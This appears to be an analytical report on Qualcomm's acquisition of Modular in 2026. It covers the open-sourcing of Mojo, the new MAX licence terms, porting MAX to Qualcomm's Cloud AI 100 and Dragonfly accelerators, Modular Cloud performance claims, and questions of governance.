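Qualcomm reportedly wanted to buy another company that June as well as Modular. Asianet Newsable's *QCOM Is Reportedly In Advanced Talks For $4B Acquisition Of AI Startup* mentioned a second possible deal worth up to $10 billion. TMGM's *Qualcomm Nears Acquisition of AI Chip Startup Modular Inc*, a note from an online broker, identified the other company as Tenstorrent, a start-up that designs AI chips, and put the price at $8–10 billion. It described these talks as advanced too. Together, the two purchases could have cost Qualcomm up to about $14 billion.

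Tenstorrent would have given Qualcomm more accelerator designs, and Modular would have supplied the software to run them. Qualcomm would have spent much more on hardware than on software, since Tenstorrent's price would have been two to three times Modular's.

There is no sign that Qualcomm completed the purchase of Tenstorrent. The list of acquisitions in its July report includes Alphawave, Modular and seven smaller businesses that cost $1.1 billion in total, but not Tenstorrent. Paying in stock would have required roughly 40 to 50 million new shares at the June price. Qualcomm had 1,070 million shares outstanding on 2 November, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). That was 20 million more than on 27 July, the day before it completed the Modular deal, in which Modular's owners received 18 million shares. Paying cash for Tenstorrent at the reported price would have taken nearly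 all the cash and securities Qualcomm held in June, or a lot of new debt.

### A neutral layer with a chipmaker as its owner

Amon presented the Modular purchase as an investment in open software. He expected data centres to combine chips from several makers, and argued in the announcement that "horizontal platforms" that gave customers "real choice" would prevail. Lattner said that Qualcomm offered Modular the "scale and platform reach" to pursue its original mission faster.

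Qualcomm has a commercial reason to keep the software open to other chips. It sells very little to data centres, so it has few customers there to lose. Companies that depend on Nvidia's CUDA are not possible customers for Qualcomm unless they can move their models to other chips without rewriting them. Some customers may also be more willing to try an unfamiliar accelerator if they know the same software will let them switch to AMD or back to Nvidia later.

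Analysts at NAND Research found this reasoning persuasive. They called the price steep compared with Modular's last valuation but thought it justified, because few companies had both the software and the engineers to make non-Nvidia chips a low-risk choice. Their approval depended on the software remaining "credibly open". Holger Mueller of Constellation Research saw the deal as Qualcomm's move beyond hardware into infrastructure and even platform software.

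Lattner himself had made one of the best arguments against such an arrangement a year earlier, when he doubted that other chipmakers would support Intel's SYCL tools, because a competitor controlled them. Like Qualcomm, Intel had a small share of the market for AI accelerators and stood to gain from weakening CUDA. If Intel's interest in portability was not enough to win its rivals' support, Qualcomm's may not be either.

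Lattner had also said that he and Davis needed to work outside the large technology companies because the problem they were trying to solve was "structural". Qualcomm is more interested in portability than Google or Meta were, but it is still a large company with its own products to sell.

Modular's relationship with chipmakers was already awkward before the sale because, as WIRED pointed out, it was a partner of Nvidia, AMD and Amazon while competing with their own software. After the sale, its parent company also competed with their chips. This matters most before a new chip comes out, when outside engineers need technical details and test machines to prepare their kernels. AMD would now have to consider whether to give these to a rival's subsidiary, since the rival could learn about its plans. It could still support Modular through partners such as TensorWave, or wait until the chip was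 on sale, but then MAX would not run well on it until later.

Open-source code would reduce the risk for customers, because outsiders could add missing kernels or continue an independent version of the software if Qualcomm neglected other makers' chips. Modular's compilers were still closed-source when Qualcomm announced the deal, but Qualcomm open-sourced the Mojo compiler in August.

Qualcomm could keep every promise about openness and still favour its own accelerators by having Modular's engineers tune kernels for Dragonfly first, because the fastest kernels are specific to a chip. It promised "expanded investment" in Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud, which could pay for enough engineers to support several makers' chips at once. But it gave no schedule for other companies' chips, and it had bought Modular partly to make sure its own would be ready on the first day.

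## Modular under Qualcomm, July to December 2026

When Qualcomm completed the purchase, it promised that Modular's software would remain open and keep running on other companies' chips. Modular's *ModCon 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, specified that Modular would continue to support and optimise for many makers' chips, including those that compete directly with Qualcomm's.

Lattner still spoke for Modular, but he was now also an executive vice president of Qualcomm, a post that covered more than data centres. That autumn he spoke at Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit about a single software stack "from Edge to Cloud", according to a topic list on Modular's forum.

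### Mojo 1.0 and the release of the compiler

Modular released Mojo 1.0 on 11 August, ahead of its autumn target (Modular, 2026). The final changes removed duplicate features, leaving, for example, one pointer type and one keyword for declaring variables. The compiler also caught more memory errors. For example, it now reports an error if a program keeps a reference to an item in a list and then appends to the list, because appending may move the list to a larger area of memory and leave the reference pointing to the wrong place.

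At its conference on 18 August, Modular told developers that their code "won't break out from under you". In the release announcement, however, it wrote that changes during the 1.x series "should primarily be additive". Modular may still make breaking changes, which it intends to manage as mature languages such as C++ do. The stability guarantee covers only Mojo, and in the same announcement Modular said that it would retire one of MAX's installation packages in the next release.

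On 18 August Modular published the compiler and its tools under the Apache 2.0 licence, with the exceptions that LLVM uses. Anyone may use, change and sell the code. Peddie explains that, under the exceptions, a company doesn't have to credit Modular in every program it compiles with Mojo. Qualcomm can't withdraw the licence from code it has already released, so developers could continue Mojo without Qualcomm if it neglected the language or closed later versions.

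At first outsiders could read and copy the compiler but not contribute to it. Modular said it had to be deliberate about contributions in an era of AI coding, and aimed to accept them by the end of the year. It began accepting them with Mojo 1.1 on 17 September, more than three months early. Linuxiac's *Mojo 1.1 Programming Language Opens Its Compiler to External Contributions* (2026) adds that Modular moved its internal list of compiler issues to public trackers. Mojo 1.2 followed on 22 October.

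These steps are only weak evidence of Qualcomm's intentions, because Modular had planned to open the compiler long before the sale. Willison dates the promise to May 2023, and in June 2025 Lattner committed to fulfilling it by the end of 2026. Qualcomm could have stopped the release but didn't. Peddie argues that Modular's strategy already suited Qualcomm, because Qualcomm had never stood to earn much from compiler licences.

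### A new licence for MAX

At the August conference, Modular removed MAX's limit of eight devices for commercial use on accelerators other than Nvidia's. This helped customers with AMD's chips, but it also solved a problem for Qualcomm. Qualcomm's accelerators fell under the limit, so a customer with more than eight of them would have needed a separate agreement with Qualcomm's own subsidiary. Kausch had pointed out in *Open Source even after Qualcomm takeover?*, on the day of the June announcement, that the rule would become "weird" once MAX supported Qualcomm's chips.

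Modular also promised in August to make MAX source-available, and it published the remaining code on 22 October. Modular's *MAX is now source available and open to everyone* lists the graph compiler, the runtime (which manages a model while it runs) and the code that connects MAX to CPUs and GPUs. Companies can now build and sell products with MAX without paying fees or royalties. Modular's licence of 21 October no longer requires approval for custom hardware.

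The new licence still restricts what companies can do with the code:

- They may give or sell modified versions to others only as compiled programs, without the source code. They may publish modified source code only in a copy meant for contributing to one of Modular's projects.
- They may not feed MAX to an AI system to produce software that replaces it, although they may use AI to understand or improve MAX.
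- Companies that sell AI training or inference as a hosted service with MAX must display a "Modular Accelerated" mark, and need Modular's written approval for the materials that carry it.
- Modular may change the terms for future releases. Customers can keep using an older release under its original terms.

Under the first restriction, a chipmaker that fell out with Qualcomm could maintain a private version of MAX and ship it to customers, but could not organise an independent open project around it. Outsiders have more freedom to use MAX's kernels, model code and serving software, which remain under Apache 2.0. To build an open alternative, they would have to combine those parts with a new graph compiler and runtime, and the second restriction means they couldn't give MAX's code to an AI coding tool to help write the new software.

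Modular justifies these limits by arguing that MAX can't unify programming across chips if every company develops its own incompatible version. It points to what happened with MLIR, and TVM's history also supports the argument. But LLVM survived the independent versions that its licence allows. In 2022 Modular credited LLVM's success to people's freedom to take the pieces they needed, and it now advertises its planned alliance as "LLVM, but for AI".

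The branding rule could be awkward for the companies whose support Modular most needs. Amazon and Google both design AI chips and sell hosted AI services. If they built such a service on MAX, they would have to advertise the brand of a competing chipmaker's subsidiary.

The right to change the terms also gives Qualcomm some power over existing customers. If Qualcomm reintroduced device limits, customers could stay on an old release, but that release would not support new models and chips. Modular scheduled a live question-and-answer session about the licence for 10 November, almost three weeks after the licence took effect.

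### How MAX reached Qualcomm's accelerators

Before the sale, MAX ran only on CPUs and GPUs. At the conference, Modular announced support for AWS's Trainium, Google's TPUs and two families of Qualcomm accelerators. *Modular and Qualcomm: Same code, new silicon* (Reyes, Handa and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers from both companies, describes the Qualcomm work and is the best evidence so far of how far Modular's approach works beyond GPUs.

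They started with the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, a card with four chips, each with 16 cores and 32 gigabytes of memory. Each core has a vector engine, which applies one instruction to many numbers, and a matrix engine for matrix multiplication. For speed, programmers must move data into a small, fast memory themselves instead of relying on automatic caches, and schedule the transfers to keep the arithmetic units busy.

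The chip also divides work differently from a GPU. A GPU kernel that adds an amount to every number in an array can use one thread per number and needs no loop. On Qualcomm's chip, a few threads each take a range of numbers. This version is adapted from the engineers' own example:

```mojo
def add_to_all(data: UnsafePointer[Float32, MutAnyOrigin], amount: Float32):
    var (start, end) = npu_work_range(COUNT)
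    for i in range(start, end):
        data[i] += amount
```

If `COUNT` is 1,000 and the chip runs 50 threads, each thread handles 20 numbers. The kernel is different from the one for a GPU, though it is written in the same language. The "same code" in the title refers mainly to the model description and the server.

Reyes and colleagues began with the compiler. LLVM already had a back end for Hexagon, the processor design these chips use, so Mojo could produce machine code through it. The engineers then connected `DeviceContext`, the part of Mojo's library that reserves memory and starts kernels, to Qualcomm's driver software. One obstacle was that Mojo passes a kernel's inputs as separate typed values, while Qualcomm's interface takes a list of memory addresses. The engineers wrote the conversion in Mojo, to run at compile time, without changing the compiler. This supports Modular's claim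 that engineers can handle a chip's peculiarities in the library.

Their first complete model was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. MAX initially ran it 1.6 times slower than an existing PyTorch version for the same chip. Three weeks later, MAX was 6.7 times faster than the PyTorch version, partly because the engineers had fused the operations in each layer and reduced the delay when the driver starts a kernel. These delays matter most in a small model, where each kernel has little to calculate, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

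The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 was a more realistic test. Its parameters take up about 62 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers, so the engineers divided them among all four chips, about 15.5 gigabytes each. In every layer, the chips calculate partial results and then combine them. Qualcomm's communication software coordinates this through the server's CPU, which adds delay.

The engineers also had to decide when to use each engine. The matrix engine needs its data in a special arrangement, and rearranging the data takes time. Generating one token for one user involves too little arithmetic to justify the rearrangement, so MAX uses the vector engine. For larger batches it switches to the matrix engine. With speculative decoding, it uses the matrix engine even for one user, because a small model proposes three tokens and Gemma 4 processes four positions at once.

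MAX ran Gemma 4 at a speed "on par" with Qualcomm's existing software, though the engineers published no figures. Parity is a respectable result for a first version on an unfamiliar kind of chip. Customers gained no speed by switching, but they could use the same server and model code as on Nvidia and AMD chips.

Reyes and colleagues report that engineers wrote matrix-multiplication and attention kernels specifically for the new accelerator, and made a variant of GPT-2 with fused operations for it. The kernel work contradicts their claim that no part of the software stack needs rewriting for a new accelerator. It also matches what Modular's GPU kernels had already shown, that the fastest code still depends on the chip. The engineers saved work by reusing the graph compiler, server and testing tools, which made later additions quick. Enabling and tuning a version of Gemma 4 that uses only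 part of its parameters for each token took a couple of days.

### What "support" meant for each chip

Modular used the same word for chips at very different stages.

| Accelerator | Who added it | What Modular reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | Modular and Qualcomm | Serves Gemma 4, at a speed on par with existing software |
| Qualcomm Dragonfly AI 200 | Modular and Qualcomm | Compiler works and GPT-2 runs, with other parts still to test and optimise |
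| Google TPU | HTEC, with help from Modular | Support added, no speeds given |
| AWS Trainium | Not stated | Support added, no speeds given |

In August, Dragonfly, the product Qualcomm needs Modular for, could run only a model from 2019. Reyes and colleagues say the Cloud AI 100 was already serving tokens in Modular Cloud, but Modular said in the conference announcement that it would bring all the new chips into production there "over the coming months".

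Outsiders also can't yet inspect most of this work. In October, Modular released the source code that lets MAX run on CPUs and on Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips. It said it would publish the code for other chips, including Qualcomm's Dragonfly and Google's TPU, in the following months.

### The claim of tenfold less effort

Modular said at the conference that adding the new accelerators took less than a tenth of the engineering effort such work traditionally requires. It did not say how many engineers or months either took. NAND Research reported that the work took a tenth of the effort needed with earlier versions of Modular's own platform, but Modular's announcement supports only the comparison with traditional work.

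The TPU is the most useful example because HTEC, an engineering services company, led the work and Modular assisted. Modular says HTEC added support for the TPU in "only a few months with only a few engineers". If that means four engineers for four months, the work took 16 engineer-months, and the traditional method would have taken more than 160.

That is believable if the alternative is to write a compiler, kernels and a server from scratch. But a chipmaker can also connect its chip to PyTorch or vLLM, which already have models and serving tools. A comparison with that option would be fairer, but Modular gave no figures for it.

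The Qualcomm project suggests a smaller saving. It had a compiler back end, driver software and a communication library to build on, and Qualcomm's engineers could explain the hardware and fix problems. Reyes and colleagues say they went from a working Mojo compiler to serving Gemma 4 in under three months. Elsewhere they say it took under six months to go from the first Gemma 4 kernel to a live endpoint. They may have stopped counting at different stages, and six months is the safer figure.

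The work began before Qualcomm owned Modular. The engineers published their account three weeks after the deal closed, and optimising GPT-2 alone had taken about three weeks. Qualcomm may therefore have seen some of Modular's software running on its own chips before completing the purchase.

HTEC's work is nonetheless good evidence that an outside company can add support for a chip. If other chipmakers can do the same, they will depend less on how Qualcomm assigns Modular's engineers. `DeviceContext` still assumed that chips start work the way GPUs do, so Reyes and colleagues had to adapt it for Qualcomm's chips. They are redesigning it to make adding chips easier.

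### Modular Cloud and its speed

Modular opened its cloud service to the public at the conference. Its main named customer was MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that serves its M3 model on dedicated servers. M3 can handle up to a million tokens at a time. If it needed as much KV cache per token as Llama 3.1 8B, a million tokens would take 131 gigabytes, more than an H100 can hold, and with ordinary attention the GPUs would have to read all of it at every step. M3 uses sparse attention, which selects only the relevant blocks of the cache, and Modular wrote special kernels for this.

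According to Modular, MiniMax's servers process billions of tokens a minute, and one billion a minute is 1.44 trillion a day. Modular had reported in September 2025 that its software helped produce trillions of tokens a day, so the new figure doesn't show that total use had grown. Unlike the earlier figure, though, it is for a named company using Modular's paid service. Modular doesn't say whether the count includes the tokens in users' prompts, which cost much less to process than the tokens in answers.

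For several months before the public launch, Modular had offered models under the name ModelRun through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to competing hosts. Modular said that its endpoints "consistently ranked at or near the top" there for latency (how long users wait) and throughput, and that results from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, were similar. The announcement gives no speeds, dates, model names or competitors for either claim.

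A high ranking would also be hard to interpret. These services compare hosts that may use different chips and number formats, and they measure each host under its current load. Larger batches slow down each user's answers, so a new host with few customers can look much faster than a busy one with identical software. Modular's own test of Gemma 4 on Nvidia's B200 is more informative about MAX because it compared two servers on the same chip.

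### One owner and no foundation

Users began to worry about Qualcomm's control as soon as it announced the deal. Kausch wrote that Qualcomm "hasn't had a pro open-source image so far" and hoped that hobbyists and tiny start-ups would keep free access. Modular replied that it would still open-source Mojo that year but couldn't answer the other questions yet. It has since kept that promise, and the October licence lets start-ups use MAX without paying. Techzine, citing The Register, raised the concern that Qualcomm could steer Mojo's development. Modular answered that the acquisition changed nothing.

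Analysts asked who would make decisions once Qualcomm's interests differed from those of other chipmakers. NAND Research said Modular's weakest point was its dependence on a single parent company, and that Qualcomm must show that Modular is independent enough to attract contributions from competitors. It compared Modular with the UXL Foundation, a consortium that develops Intel's oneAPI as a shared standard. Peddie did not understand why Qualcomm had not handed Mojo to the Khronos Group, the standards body that maintains OpenCL.

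Before the sale, Lattner had in effect answered Peddie by blaming OpenCL's failure in AI partly on its committee. When Modular released the compiler, it repeated that small teams design better languages than committees do.

That is a good argument about design, but a foundation doesn't have to design the language. It could own the name and the code and guarantee outsiders a say in which changes to accept, while Lattner's team continued to do most of the work. At present, Qualcomm's employees decide which contributions enter the official version of Mojo. If they rejected changes that helped a competitor, the competitor's engineers could maintain their own version, but that would cause the fragmentation that Modular wants to avoid.

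Modular's alternative is an alliance of chipmakers, model developers, cloud companies and data-centre operators. Modular promises members a direct role in adapting MAX to their products and in "helping shape" its future. It didn't say in its August announcement whether members could overrule the company. In October the alliance was still a few months from launch.

The most encouraging sign is that AMD sent a speaker to the August conference. ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Modular Open-Sourced at ModCon 2026* (2026) called this "a big deal" because AMD already earns substantial revenue from AI GPUs and could have treated Qualcomm as a competitor. NAND Research agreed that the appearance was significant. Still, sending a speaker is a small commitment, and early access to unreleased chips would be a much stronger one. d-Matrix, a start-up that makes AI chips, also endorsed Modular. Microsoft is helping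 to bring Mojo to Windows, although Modular gave no release date.

Even with neutral governance, Nvidia would still lead in libraries. Peddie thought the outcome would depend on whether Qualcomm paid for enough work on libraries and tools over the next 18 months. He also noted that Modular's engineering leaders include Mostafa Hagog, who ran the Nvidia teams behind cuDNN and CUTLASS. Modular therefore knows how to build such libraries, but it has to support chips from several makers, while Nvidia supports only its own.

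### Amazon and Qualcomm's autumn results

On 8 September Qualcomm announced its agreement with Amazon on several generations of data-centre products. Hale (2026), in *Qualcomm signs $4 billion "multi-generational" data center and AI deal with AWS*, reported that Amazon would use Qualcomm's hardware in future data centres. If the deal's $4 billion covers several generations, only part of it will count towards Qualcomm's target of $5 billion in data-centre revenue for the year to September 2027.

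It is unclear whether Modular plays any part in the agreement. Modular's support for Trainium could help Amazon if it wants to run the same models on its own chips and Qualcomm's. But Amazon already builds its own software for Trainium and has the resources to write kernels for another accelerator.

Qualcomm's autumn results made data centres more important to its plans. EconoTimes reported that phone-chip revenue had fallen again and that Qualcomm had kept its data-centre target. This gives Qualcomm a reason to keep paying for Modular's work, but also to put Dragonfly first when engineers are scarce.
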